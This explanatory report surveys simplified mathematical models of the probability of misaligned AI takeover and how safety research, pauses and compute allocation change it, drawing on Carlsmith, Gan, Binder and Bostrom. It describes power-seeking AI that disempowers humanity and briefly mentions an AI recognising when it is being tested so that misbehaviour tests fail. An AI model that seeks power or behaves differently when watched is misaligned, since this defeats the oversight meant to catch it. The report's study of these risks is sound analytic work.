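# How safety research changes the probability of a rogue AI takeover in simplified models

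## What a simplified model of AI takeover contains

A simplified model of AI takeover is a small set of equations, or the rules of a playable game, that connects the development of AI with the chance that humans lose control of it. Takeover means an irreversible loss of human control to misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers did not intend. Some papers call this event a "catastrophe" or a "disaster", but this report calls it a takeover throughout.

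Economists, philosophers and AI researchers have built simplified models of AI takeover since the 2010s. Most address how much additional safety research by developers reduces the chance of takeover, and under what assumptions. Safety research is work that makes AI systems less likely to cause harm: alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intend), interpretability (finding out what happens inside it) and testing. It uses computing power and staff that could have gone into a stronger product.

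Nobody has seen an AI takeover, so nobody can check a model's estimate of its probability against past cases. According to *dynamical models of ai governability*, a blog post by the AI research group EleutherAI, the value of such a model is that it can help people find the uncertainties that would reverse its prediction and the points where an intervention would have a large effect.

Most of the models contain a path for capability, which is a single index of how powerful the most advanced AI is, and an amount of safety research, measured in money, people or computing power. A rule turns the two into a probability of takeover. In some models, the modeller sets the amount of research by hand. Others add actors who choose it, such as a developer who wants to finish first or a regulator who can slow developers down. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) describes one developer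 that divides a growing stock of computing power among paying customers, research on stronger AI and safety research, under a rule that a regulator sets in advance. The rival developer makes no choices and is represented only by a deadline for each advance.

### Hazard, and how it turns into a probability

Many models let danger build up month by month. Their unit is the hazard: the rate per month at which takeover happens, given that it has not happened yet. Adding the hazard up over a period gives the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of takeover in that period is

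P = 1 − e^(−H).

If the hazard of takeover is 1 percent a month for a year, the cumulative hazard is 12 × 0.01 = 0.12, and the probability of takeover is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. This is slightly less than 12 percent because takeover can happen only once. Calculating month by month gives nearly the same figure. The chance of avoiding takeover for twelve months, at 99 percent each, is 0.99^12, or 88.6 percent, which leaves an 11.4 percent chance of takeover. The exponential formula is the limit of this calculation as the year is divided into shorter and shorter intervals.

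The correction from cumulative hazard to probability is small when the danger is low but large when it is high, and cumulative hazard, unlike probability, can exceed 1. Gan uses the inverse formula, H = −ln(1 − P), to convert a takeover probability of 75 percent into a cumulative hazard of ln 4, or about 1.386. Halving that hazard lowers the probability to 50 percent, rather than 37.5 percent. Modellers accept the extra unit because hazards from different months and sources can be added together, unlike probabilities.

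Gan uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between state hazard and step hazard. State hazard comes from having an AI of a given capability in existence. It grows with the time spent at that level, because a system already in use may act against its developers' intentions on any given day. Step hazard comes from training a stronger AI whose properties nobody yet knows. It grows with the capability gained, however long the advance takes.

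To illustrate how the two hazards combine, suppose the current AI carries a state hazard of 0.01 a month and the next advance carries a total step hazard of 0.05. A developer that takes ten months over the advance accumulates a hazard of 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15, which gives a takeover probability of 14 percent. If it takes twenty months and learns nothing about safety in that time, the hazard is 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25 and the probability is 22 percent.

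### Three ways to build the probability

Hazard is one of several ways to model takeover. The oldest approach is to break takeover into a chain of conditions, give each a probability assuming the earlier ones hold, and multiply the probabilities. The best-known example is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), written at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. It concerns AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what gaining power over people would involve, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power.

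| Premise, by 2070 | Probability, given the premises above it | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than superficially attractive ones that would | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
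| This power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, a drastic loss in the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% |

The fifth row is takeover, and the sixth is a judgment about how bad takeover would be. All six inputs are Carlsmith's own guesses, which he asks readers to hold "very lightly". Replacing them with low and high guesses gives a product ranging from about 1 percent to about 40 percent. By May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent.

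Carlsmith also lists ways a long chain of premises can mislead. People find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have come true, so they treat the later ones as more independent than they are. They also hesitate to give any single premise a very high probability, so each added premise lowers the product. And takeover might happen without every premise being true, which makes the product a lower bound. As a partial check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about 5 percent. He concedes that this is weak reassurance, because he already had the six-premise answer in mind.

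Modellers later turned the chain into interactive software. Users set the six probabilities with sliders, and can replace each one with a spread of values fitted to the disagreement among experts who had reviewed the report. As the spread widens, the median risk falls from 5 percent to below 1 percent. A two-link chain with invented numbers shows why. If each link is independently either 10 or 90 percent, with even odds, the product is 1, 9, 9 or 81 percent, all equally likely. The median is 9 percent, but the mean is 25 percent, the same as for two links of 50 percent. The mean is the figure that matters for a decision, and the spread doesn't change it as long as the links are independent. If the chain is rewritten as a list of things that must all go right for humanity, more uncertainty makes the risk look higher instead.

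In a chain model, safety research lowers the probability of one of the steps. In Carlsmith's version, it would most naturally affect the third premise, on how hard it is to build a system that does not seek power. But he sets aside the question of which interventions would lower the risk, so his report doesn't specify how much a given amount of research would change the 40 percent probability he gives that premise. Users of the model have to supply that estimate themselves. For example, in an invented chain, a developer builds powerful AI (90 percent), the AI is misaligned (80 percent), and humans fail to correct it in time (50 percent). The product is 36 percent. If research halves the probability of misalignment, the product falls to 18 percent.

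Another kind of model uses a single random draw, made when a developer finishes the AI, to decide whether it goes wrong. Safety research done beforehand sets the odds. The racing model of Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman works like this. If the risk starts at the same invented 36 percent, research that halves it brings it to 18 percent, whether the work was done years ahead or the night before. Research that arrives after the draw has no effect. This simplicity is an advantage when the modeller wants to study how several developers behave towards one another, because the algebra stays short.

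If the hazard accrues over time, the timing of the research matters. For example, an invented 36 percent probability of takeover, with the hazard spread evenly over one year, corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.446, or about 0.037 a month. If research halves the hazard from the first month, the probability falls to 20 percent. If it halves the hazard only from the seventh month, the probability falls only to 28 percent. Halving the probability directly would give 18 percent. "Research that halves the danger" can therefore mean any of these three results, depending on how the model is built, which a reader may not notice. When the risk is small, halving the hazard from the start gives nearly the same result as halving the probability, but late research still reduces the risk by less.

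### Calibrated scenarios and estimates

An insurer can estimate the accident rate of young drivers by counting accidents among a large number of them, and more data shrink the margin of error. No such count exists for AI takeover, and Gan points out that no one has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes.

Modellers instead calibrate, which means they pick target numbers and choose parameters that make the model reproduce them. In the invented year above, suppose a modeller believes that the risk is 36 percent as things stand and that doubling the research budget would bring it to 20 percent. The first belief fixes the hazard at 0.037 a month, and the second means that the extra research halves it. Reporting that the model gives 36 and 20 percent adds no information, because the modeller put both numbers in. The 28 percent for research that takes effect from the seventh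 month is new information, because it was derived from the two beliefs and the form of the equations. Someone who rejects the beliefs can change them and run the model again.

Gan's main scenario takes its targets from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. One target is a 75 percent chance of takeover if development runs at full speed. Gan writes that the resulting numbers "are not estimates". The same caution applies to nearly every probability in this literature, including those given to a decimal place.

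### Where the target probabilities come from

The targets come mostly from asking people, and the answers differ by more than a factor of ten. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the largest survey, which collected the views of 2,778 researchers in 2023. In one question, respondents estimated the chance that AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent among 1,321 respondents. The mean was much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. The organisers randomly assigned respondents to three wordings, one of them limited to the next hundred years. The wording changed the answer only a little, with a median of 5 or 10 percent for each version, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

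The estimate depends far more on who is asked. Before a public event at Harvard, the organisers asked the audience an adapted version of the question, and the median answer was between 40 and 60 percent. In February 2026, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in work on existential risk and AI safety gave a median of 25 percent and a mean of 34 percent, with individual answers from 5 to 95 percent. Both groups were self-selected for interest in the danger. Selection can also work the other way. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety.

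The questions also concern different events. The 59 safety leaders gave a probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 from any cause, not just AI, and some did not count a future in which human values still steer events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the answers of a panel asked in May and June 2026 about an AI-caused catastrophe in which more than a tenth of the people alive die within five years. The median expert gave this a 2 percent chance by 2100 if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and a 10 percent chance if it is rapid. That figure could include a terrorist attack with an AI-designed weapon, but not a takeover without deaths. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, separate takeover from extinction, which in their scenarios may follow at once or much later, and they note that "p(doom)" usually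 refers to extinction within this century. The closest match to the event in the models is an estimate by the forecasting group Samotsvety, cited by Gan, of a 25 percent chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100.

These disagreements are even larger on the hazard scale. Probabilities of 5, 25 and 75 percent correspond to cumulative hazards of 0.051, 0.288 and 1.386, so the highest is 27 times the lowest. The monthly hazard also depends on the period. A 25 percent risk spread evenly from 2026 to 2100 is about 0.0003 a month. Gan models only 18 months, from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. Spread over those months, the same risk is 0.016 a month, about fifty times as much. Using an estimate for the whole century in a model of those 18 months therefore assumes that all the risk falls within them. Gan explicitly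 makes this kind of assumption in the baseline, which stops counting hazard when the period ends, on the grounds that an AI that capable, if still under control, could help align its successors.

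## Safety research as knowledge that lowers later risk

Gan's model follows one developer through the takeoff period, from automated software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts. Much of AI research is software engineering, so during this period each new AI speeds up work on its successor. The model has four equations, for computing power, capability, safety knowledge and hazard. Safety knowledge is the accumulated result of safety research, measured by how far it lowers later hazard. Because it accumulates, a month of early research still reduces the hazard from every stronger AI that follows, and most of the model's results depend on this. A later section covers Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which applies the same equations to a race between developers.

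### Computing power and capability

The developer's stock of computing power, K, grows at a constant rate G:

K(t) = K₀ e^(Gt).

Here t is the number of months since the takeoff period began, and K₀ is the stock at that point. Gan chooses G so that the stock doubles every six months, which makes it grow eightfold over 18 months. The computing power used to train AI models has grown at roughly this pace since the early 2010s.

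The developer divides this stock into three shares that add up to one: i for paying customers, x for capability research and s, the safety share, for safety research. At full speed, meaning the developer's usual division with no regulation, customers get 45 percent, capability research 50 percent and safety research 5 percent.

Capability, F, runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at the end. It grows at the pace

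dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε.

The product xK is the computing power used for capability research. Gan sets the exponent ε to one half, so a developer has to quadruple this computing power to double its pace. The factor φ(F) represents how much AI speeds up AI research, and it rises tenfold between the start and the end. The computing power grows eightfold, which by itself makes research √8, or about 2.8, times as fast. Together, the two effects make research about 28 times as fast at the end as at the start. The developer therefore needs 15.1 months to cover the first half of the capability range and only 2.9 months to cover the second half.

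Growing computing power also shortens the delay caused by cutting capability research. If a developer halves its research share, its pace at any given capability and date falls to 1/√2, or 71 percent, of what it would have been. It would finish 7.5 months late with a constant stock of computing power, but only 4.1 months late with a growing one, because it reaches each later level with more computing power than it would have had at full speed.

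### Safety knowledge and hazard

Safety knowledge, S, starts at zero and grows at the rate

dS/dt = σ × y(s).

Safety productivity, σ, is the amount of safety knowledge a month of research produces at the usual 5 percent safety share. The function y(s) adjusts this amount for other safety shares and equals 1 at 5 percent. Safety productivity could change as AI improves, which Gan's general equation allows for, but σ is constant in the main scenario.

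The last equation brings capability and knowledge together:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S).

The first term in the brackets, h(F), is the state hazard per month at capability F. The second is the step hazard. It multiplies k(F), the hazard per unit of capability gained, by the pace to give a monthly rate. Their sum is the monthly hazard if nobody had learned anything about safety since the takeoff period began, and e^(−S) is the fraction of that hazard that remains with safety knowledge S. Each additional 0.693 of safety knowledge (the natural logarithm of 2) halves the hazard. With Gan's fitted productivity of 0.086 a month, a month of research at the usual share removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard, and eight months remove half.

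At the end of the full-speed path, state hazard and step hazard are each 2.82 a month, or 5.6 together. Eighteen months of safety research have by then produced 18 × 0.086 = 1.55 of safety knowledge, which multiplies the hazard by e^(−1.55) = 0.21 and lowers it to 1.20 a month. If the hazard stayed at that level for one month, the probability of takeover during the month would be 70 percent.

By itself, a slower pace adds state hazard and leaves the total step hazard unchanged. Slowing down therefore helps only if the developer learns enough about safety in the extra time to outweigh the longer exposure. The next section works through this comparison.

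### Where the 75 and 40 percent come from

The two risk figures that set the model's scale come from *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 blog post by the AI Futures Project. The post describes several ways the US government could slow development of the most capable AI. In the option the group considers ideal, independent assessors with employee-level access to each company estimate how much existential risk its work creates, and the government requires the company to keep that risk below a limit.

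The group illustrates such a limit with numbers given "for the sake of example", warning that it is highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment. In the example, assessors judge that a full-speed takeoff period would last a year and a half and carry a 75 percent chance of irreversible takeover. The risk limit could reduce that chance to around 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three leading companies, the group puts the average risk at roughly 1 percent per company per month. The hazard formula gives about the same figure, since a 40 percent probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.511, and dividing this by three companies and 18 months gives 0.0095.

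Gan takes the 18 months, the 75 percent and the 40 percent from this example. The AI Futures Project also estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted, and Gan uses this as the longest delay a regulator can accept. Gan chose the remaining inputs, including the usual computing shares, the tenfold improvement in research, an even split between state and step hazard, and the assumption that three quarters of the full-speed hazard arises in the second half of the capability range.

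Gan's way of modelling the proposed risk limit matters more than these choices. Under the limit, a company could reduce danger by, for example, withdrawing an AI that it caught misbehaving, paying for closer monitoring, or using a safer but less efficient design. The equations include none of these measures. Gan treats the 40 percent as the result of a twelve-month pause at the start of the takeoff period. During the pause, capability and computing power stand still while safety research continues at its usual 5 percent share. Development then follows the full-speed path. Gan labels this a modelling assumption. It attributes the whole improvement from 75 to 40 percent to one additional year of ordinary safety research. If monitoring and withdrawals would have produced part of that improvement, the true safety productivity is lower than the fitted value.

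### Fitting safety productivity

We want the σ for which the pause lowers the risk to exactly 40 percent. On the hazard scale, the 75 percent risk at full speed is 1.386 and the 40 percent target is 0.511.

At a productivity of 0.0861, twelve months of research produce 1.033 of safety knowledge, which multiplies all later hazard by e^(−1.033) = 0.356. The full-speed hazard of 1.386 therefore becomes 0.493. The pause also has a cost, because the initial AI remains in use. Its state hazard is only 0.00235 a month, and there is no step hazard while capability stands still. Twelve months at that rate would add 0.028, but the rate falls as research proceeds, so the actual addition is 0.018. Together:

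1.386 × 0.356 + 0.018 = 0.511,

and 1 − e^(−0.511) is 40 percent. The waiting cost hardly affects the answer. Without it, the fitted productivity would be 0.083.

If safety research is half as productive, at 0.043 a month, and the full-speed risk is still 75 percent, the pause produces only 0.517 of safety knowledge. That multiplies the later hazard by 0.597, lowering it from 1.386 to 0.827. Waiting adds 0.022, slightly more than at the higher research rate, because the initial hazard falls more slowly. The total hazard is 0.849, which gives a takeover probability of 57 percent, so the pause lowers the risk by 18 percentage points instead of 35. If research produced nothing, the pause would raise the risk slightly, to just under 76 percent.

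This calculation implicitly assumes a less dangerous AI than the original fit did, because the full-speed path also includes 18 months of safety research, and its risk stays at 75 percent even though that research is half as productive. A modeller could just as well keep the AI as dangerous as before. Gan reports that halving the productivity then raises the full-speed risk from 75 to 93.5 percent, and by the same arithmetic as above, the pause lowers it only to about 81 percent. The appropriate choice depends on whether the modeller is more confident about the overall 75 percent or about the danger that AI would pose without safety research.

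Setting safety learning to zero, the limit of the second approach, helps check whether the fitted productivity is believable. With the fitted danger and no safety learning, the full-speed risk is 99.6 percent. The fit therefore implies that what developers ordinarily learn about safety, using 5 percent of their computing power, lowers the risk of takeover from 99.6 to 75 percent. A reader who accepts the 75 percent but doubts that ordinary safety work lowers risk this much should use a lower productivity.

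### Why most of the danger comes at the end

Gan assumes that the hazard per unit of capability rises ninefold over the takeoff period. This puts one quarter of the full-speed hazard in the first half of the capability range and three quarters in the second. The developer reaches the halfway point at month 15.1, so three quarters of the hazard falls in the last three of the eighteen months.

The cumulative hazard up to month 15.1 is 0.347, which corresponds to a 29 percent chance of takeover. If no takeover has happened by then, the hazard over the remaining 2.9 months is 1.04, which corresponds to a 65 percent chance. The monthly hazard rises from 0.0047 on the first day to 1.20 on the last, a factor of about 250.

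The ninefold rise is a judgment, but much of the concentration of hazard comes from accelerating capability. If every unit of capability were equally dangerous, half of the hazard would still fall in those 2.9 months, because the developer covers half of the capability range in that time. In this model, safety knowledge gained in the first year is valuable mainly because it is available before those final months. After 17 months, nearly half of the full-speed hazard (0.66 of 1.386) still lies ahead, but the developer has only one month left to learn how to reduce it.

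### Diminishing returns to the safety share

A developer can also learn faster by giving safety research more of its computing power. In the main scenario the effect is

y(s) = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(s / 0.05).

The first 0.5 is learning that requires no dedicated computing power, such as what a developer learns by studying the AI it already uses. The rest grows with the square root of the safety share. If the developer moves all its computing power into safety research, the share rises 20-fold, from 5 to 100 percent. The second term then grows only by the square root of 20, or 4.47 times, which raises y to 0.5 + 2.24 = 2.74.

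| Safety share | Learning compared with the usual share | Months needed to halve later hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 16.1 |
| 5% (usual) | 1.00 | 8.0 |
| 10% | 1.21 | 6.7 |
| 25% (a minimum suggested by the AI Futures Project) | 1.62 | 5.0 |
| 55% (all capability research moved into safety) | 2.16 | 3.7 |
| 100% | 2.74 | 2.9 |

Raising safety research's share of computing power five percentage points above the usual level cuts the time needed to halve the hazard by 1.4 months, while the last 45 points cut it by 0.8 months. Even with all its computing power in safety research, a developer in this model needs almost three months to halve the hazard once, so it cannot make up for lost time by moving a large share of its computing power to safety research at the end.

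Both halves of the formula are illustrative. If all learning depended on dedicated computing power, moving everything into safety research would multiply learning by 4.5 instead of 2.7. The formula also depends on the share of computing power given to safety research, not the amount. A 5 percent share is eight times as much computing power at the end of the takeoff period as at the start, yet it produces the same knowledge each month, as if safety problems became harder just as fast as computing power grew. Gan tests a version in which the part of learning that needs computing power grows with the amount used. In that version, a rule that moves customers' computing power into safety research without slowing capability lowers the takeover probability by 44 percentage points, compared with 29 in the main scenario.

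### Taking computing power from customers or from capability research

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares taking additional computing power for safety from customers with taking it from capability research, using the same takeoff model and the same 75 percent.

If the resources for safety research are taken from customers, capability advances on the same dates as before, so only the extra safety knowledge changes the risk. If they are taken from capability research, the developer gains the same knowledge but also slows down. The slowdown lowers risk by giving knowledge longer to accumulate before each level of capability arrives, but raises it by exposing the developer to each level's state hazard for longer.

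At the fitted productivity, the extra learning time from slower capability research lowers hazard more than the longer exposure raises it. Gan evaluates a developer that has already raised its safety share to 14.8 percent by taking from customers. Moving one more percentage point to safety from customers removes 0.033 of cumulative hazard, while moving it from capability research removes 0.041, about 25 percent more. The difference comes from slower research, which removes 0.010 through extra learning time and adds 0.002 through longer exposure. If safety productivity is below about 16 percent of the fitted value, taking the point from customers removes more hazard.

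Slowing capability research also affects customers, however, so research is not automatically the better source. Customers wait longer for better AI and for the end of the takeoff period, when the developer no longer needs capability research and can give them the computing power used for it. Gan therefore compares the two sources by how much hazard each removes per unit of service that customers lose. If customers can immediately use all the computing power freed at the end of the takeoff period, which would raise their share to 95 percent, taking computing power from customers removes 0.084 and taking it from research removes 0.062. If they can use none of it and stay at 45 percent, taking it from research removes 0.111 and is the better choice. The two sources are equally good when customers' share after the takeoff period is 63.5 percent.

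Under every rule in the table except full speed, customers lose 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth.

| Rule | Capability research | Safety | Customers | Takeover probability | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% | none |
| Constant shares, customers give up computing power | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% | none |
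| Constant shares, capability research gives it up (customers cannot use more than 45%) | 40.7% | 14.3% | 45% | 54.8% | 1.2 months |
| Customers give it up early, then get it back | 50% | 25.8%, later 5% | 24.2%, later 45% | 52.1% | none |

When the developer uses the computing power matters more here than where it comes from. In the last row, the safety share is 25.8 percent for about the first twelve months and then returns to 5 percent. The resulting risk is 5.6 percentage points lower than with a constant share that causes the same loss to customers. Early knowledge protects against nearly all the hazard of the takeoff period, and early computing power is worth less to customers because there is less of it and the AI it runs is weaker. Adjusting the shares in twelve stages instead of two brings the probability to 51 percent. If the full-speed risk is 25 percent, the same approach brings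 it to about 14 percent.

The choice between the two sources is less settled than the table suggests. If customers are willing to lose more than about 30 percent of their services, further computing power for safety should come from capability research, even when customers could use all the computing power freed at the end. This is because cutting an already small customer share further does much more harm. The same holds at the original 11.5 percent if capability research normally takes more than 64 percent of computing power, since a cut to research then causes less delay. Real developers may be above that level. Gan calculates from the accounts of Anthropic, an AI company, that at least 73 percent of its spending on computing power in the first half of 2026 did not go to serving paying customers. That figure includes free users and the company's internal use, so the research share could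 still be below 64 percent. Gan also cites an estimate that research took about half at OpenAI, another developer, in 2025.

The answer also depends on how quickly additional computing power loses value for customers. Gan assumes that value grows with the square root of the services delivered. If it grows with the fourth root, capability research should always give up some computing power. If it grows with the power three quarters, all the computing power should come from customers in both cases. No measurement settles which is right, but Gan notes that short-run estimates of demand for AI services suggest that additional services lose value quickly, which would favour taking computing power from capability research.

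These comparisons assume that safety research does not speed up capability. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capability work, and its projections assume that safety work advances capability as much as spending a fifth of its computing power directly on capability would. When Gan makes the same assumption, moving customers' computing power into safety lowers the takeover probability by 28 points instead of 29. The reduction from a one-year pause that moves research computing power into safety shrinks more, from 55 points to 49, because capability keeps advancing during the pause.

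### Does knowledge reduce every later hazard equally?

The factor e^(−S) multiplies everything in the brackets, so knowledge that halves the danger from today's AI also halves the danger from a far more capable AI, for both state hazard and step hazard. Early research is so valuable in the model because of this assumption, which could be wrong in several ways. The fitted twelve-month pause, which lowers the risk to 40 percent, shows how much each error would matter.

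Safety methods may stop working as AI becomes more capable. An interpretability method developed on one kind of AI might not work on a successor with a different internal structure, and a test for misbehaviour might fail with an AI that can recognise when it is being tested. Gan represents this by letting knowledge fade as capability rises:

dS/dt = σ × y(s) − d × (dF/dt) × S.

With d = 0.693, half of the knowledge a developer has at the start is still useful at the end. The knowledge gained in the pause shrinks from 1.033 to 0.517, so the hazard of the final AI falls to 60 percent of its full-speed value instead of 36 percent. If the hazard at full speed is otherwise unchanged, the risk after the pause is about 52 percent, and a third of the improvement is lost. Gan's own calculation is for a stronger measure, a year's pause at the start with all research computing power moved into safety.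 That measure lowers the risk by 60 percentage points if knowledge lasts and by 44 if half of it fades.

Research might also reduce only one kind of hazard. Better monitoring of an AI already in use reduces state hazard, but it may reveal little about what the next round of training will produce. In the extreme case where knowledge reduces only state hazard, half of the 1.386 remains unchanged, and the pause brings the total to about 0.957 and the risk to 62 percent.

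Research may be unable to reduce some of the hazard, for instance because developers ignore its findings. If this is true of one fifth of the hazard, a figure invented for illustration, the pause lowers the risk to 50 percent. The limit matters more for larger research efforts. In Gan's equation, enough safety knowledge can bring the hazard arbitrarily close to zero. If research cannot reduce one fifth of it, a cumulative hazard of 0.277 remains however much research a developer does, and the risk at the full-speed pace cannot fall below 24 percent.

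Gan's model also assumes that the productivity of safety research stays constant. The AI Futures Project, the source of the model's targets, argues instead that extra time late in the takeoff period is much more valuable than extra time early on, because the more capable AI available by then can help with alignment. Its 40 percent figure describes a regime that could concentrate the delay late in takeoff, but Gan fits that figure to a pause at the very beginning. If the project is right, an extra year at the start would achieve less than the fit assumes, and the fitted productivity of 0.086 would be too high for the early months and possibly too low for the late ones.

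## When slowing down lowers the risk and when it raises it

Delay lowers the risk if the safety knowledge gained in the extra time removes more hazard than the waiting adds. Gan gives a short derivation of this condition.

### The value of a month's delay

Suppose a developer stops advancing capability for n months while continuing its safety research, then resumes its original path, reaching every later capability level n months late. Let A be the cumulative hazard from that point on if the developer had not stopped, w the current AI's state hazard per month, and m the safety knowledge each month of research adds.

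There is no step hazard while capability stands still, so a short stop adds about w × n of hazard. The new knowledge multiplies all later hazard by e^(−mn), which is about 1 − mn for a short stop, and so removes m × n × A. The net saving per month of delay is

mA − w.

A month's delay lowers the takeover probability if mA is larger than w, and raises it if mA is smaller.

At the start of the takeoff period in Gan's main scenario, the hazard ahead (A) is 1.386, m is 0.0861 and the state hazard (w) is only 0.00235 a month. A month of research removes A × m = 0.119 of the hazard and a month of waiting adds 0.002. A one-month stop therefore gives a net reduction of 0.117, which lowers the takeover probability from 75 to 72 percent. By month 17, the hazard ahead has fallen to 0.66 and the state hazard has risen to 0.183 a month. A month of research then removes only 0.057, less than waiting adds,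 so planning a one-month stop at that point raises the overall probability from 75 to about 78 percent.

Delay stops lowering the risk at month 15.9. That date depends on how the developer uses the computing power freed from capability research. If it all goes to safety research, delay helps until month 16.7. If customers get all of the developer's computing power, including the usual safety share, learning halves and delay stops helping at month 14.8. At month 17, even moving all computing power into safety research would lower the risk by only 0.156, which is less than waiting would add.

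At the start, by contrast, delay would help even if research were far less productive. With the same hazard ahead, the break-even productivity is 0.00235 / 1.386 = 0.0017 a month, about 2 percent of the fitted value. It is this low because the initial state hazard is very low. Gan sets state hazard equal to step hazard throughout the full-speed path, and early step hazard is small because early progress is slow. If the first AI's state hazard were instead 0.02 a month, an invented figure, the break-even productivity would be 17 percent of the fitted value.

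For a stop of any length, the exact saving is

(mA − w) × (1 − e^(−mn)) / m.

The second factor is always positive, so the length of the stop doesn't affect whether it raises or lowers the risk. Research reduces the hazard of waiting and the hazard ahead by the same proportion, so if stopping for the first month lowers the risk, stopping for the twelfth does too. Any reason to resume must come from outside this calculation, such as a rival catching up.

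### Waiting while people face other dangers

Gan traces the condition to two earlier models in which waiting is risky because of dangers other than the AI itself. The older one is Damon Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), which Bostrom summarises in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). In this model, humanity faces a background danger for as long as it waits, and a one-off danger when it launches a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans. The best time to launch is when the proportional growth rate of the chance of a successful launch equals the background hazard rate.

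If the background hazard is b a year and the launch risk R falls at a constant proportional rate g, waiting a little longer costs b × (1 − R) and gains g × R. The two are equal when

R = b / (b + g).

Suppose background dangers, such as nuclear war, carry a hazard of 0.5 percent a year, and research cuts the launch risk by 10 percent a year (a g of 0.105). Humanity should wait until the launch risk falls to 4.5 percent. From 20 percent, that takes 14 years and raises the chance of a good outcome from 80 to 89 percent. If research cuts the risk by only 1 percent a year, the threshold is 33 percent, and humanity should launch at once because the risk is already below that. These numbers are invented, but they show that slow safety progress can be a reason to hurry. A government that feared for its own survival, and so put the background hazard at 5 percent a year, would accept a launch risk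 of 32 percent even with the faster research.

Bostrom counts only people alive today, and aims to maximise their expected remaining years of life rather than humanity's chance of survival. He later adjusts those years for quality and for a preference for earlier years. In his model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If a launch succeeds, medicine holds everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which raises the average to 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies. This is a narrower event than takeover, which people might survive. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, launching increases life expectancy whenever the risk of failure is below 97 percent. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 percent.

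When people can wait for safer AI, the calculation resembles Binder's. The background hazard b is now ordinary mortality, 1/40 a year, and a is the death rate after success, 1/1,400. The best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

R = (b − a) / (b + g).

The delays below come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the launch thresholds come from this formula.

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Launch once risk is below | Delay from 5% risk | From 20% | From 50% | From 80% |
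|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | none | none | none | none |
| 1% | 69% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | none | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Delays are longest when safety research progresses at an intermediate rate. If research achieves almost nothing, people die while they wait and the risk barely falls. If it works very fast, the risk is soon low enough to launch. The rate also greatly affects how much risk people should accept at launch. Starting from a risk of 80 percent, they should launch at 19 percent if research removes a tenth of the risk each year, and at 3.4 percent if it removes half.

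Bostrom then makes the preferences more realistic, one change at a time. Each row below keeps the changes from the rows above it, and safety progress is 10 percent a year in every row.

| Preferences | Delay from 20% risk | From 50% | From 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Future years count 3% less for each year of delay | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
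| Life after a successful launch is twice as good | none | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Each additional year of life adds less value | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

With the preferences in the last row, people launch at a risk of between 18 and 21 percent.

The choice of objective matters more than these refinements. With the same 10 percent safety progress, the invented background hazard of 0.5 percent a year gave a threshold of 4.5 percent, about a quarter of Bostrom's. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objected that living people also want happy lives for their children and do not want the world to end. Another argued that the ethical assumption determines the answer before any calculation. Bostrom replied that he does not endorse this view all things considered, but that it may be one component of a more plausible one.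 The long life expectancy he assumes after success and his exclusion of later generations both make high risks easier to accept, so his thresholds are of little use for working out how to minimise the chance of takeover.

### A pause just before launch

Bostrom also stops assuming that safety progress is steady. Researchers can study only the precursors of artificial general intelligence (AGI) until it exists, but then they can examine the actual system in a constrained environment and use its abilities in their own work. Bostrom expects a burst of progress at that point, followed by diminishing returns.

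In one of his scenarios, AGI arrives after five years in which research removes 5 percent of the launch risk a year. The rate then jumps to 70 percent a year for 0.3 years, falls to 25 percent for one year and 5 percent for the next five, and then stays at 2 percent. An initial risk of 50 percent falls to about 39 percent by the time AGI arrives. A pause of 1.3 years lowers it to about 20 percent, and five more years would lower it only to 16 percent. The best pause is therefore 1.3 years for an initial risk of 50 percent, compared with 9.4 months for 20 percent and 2.2 years for 80 percent.

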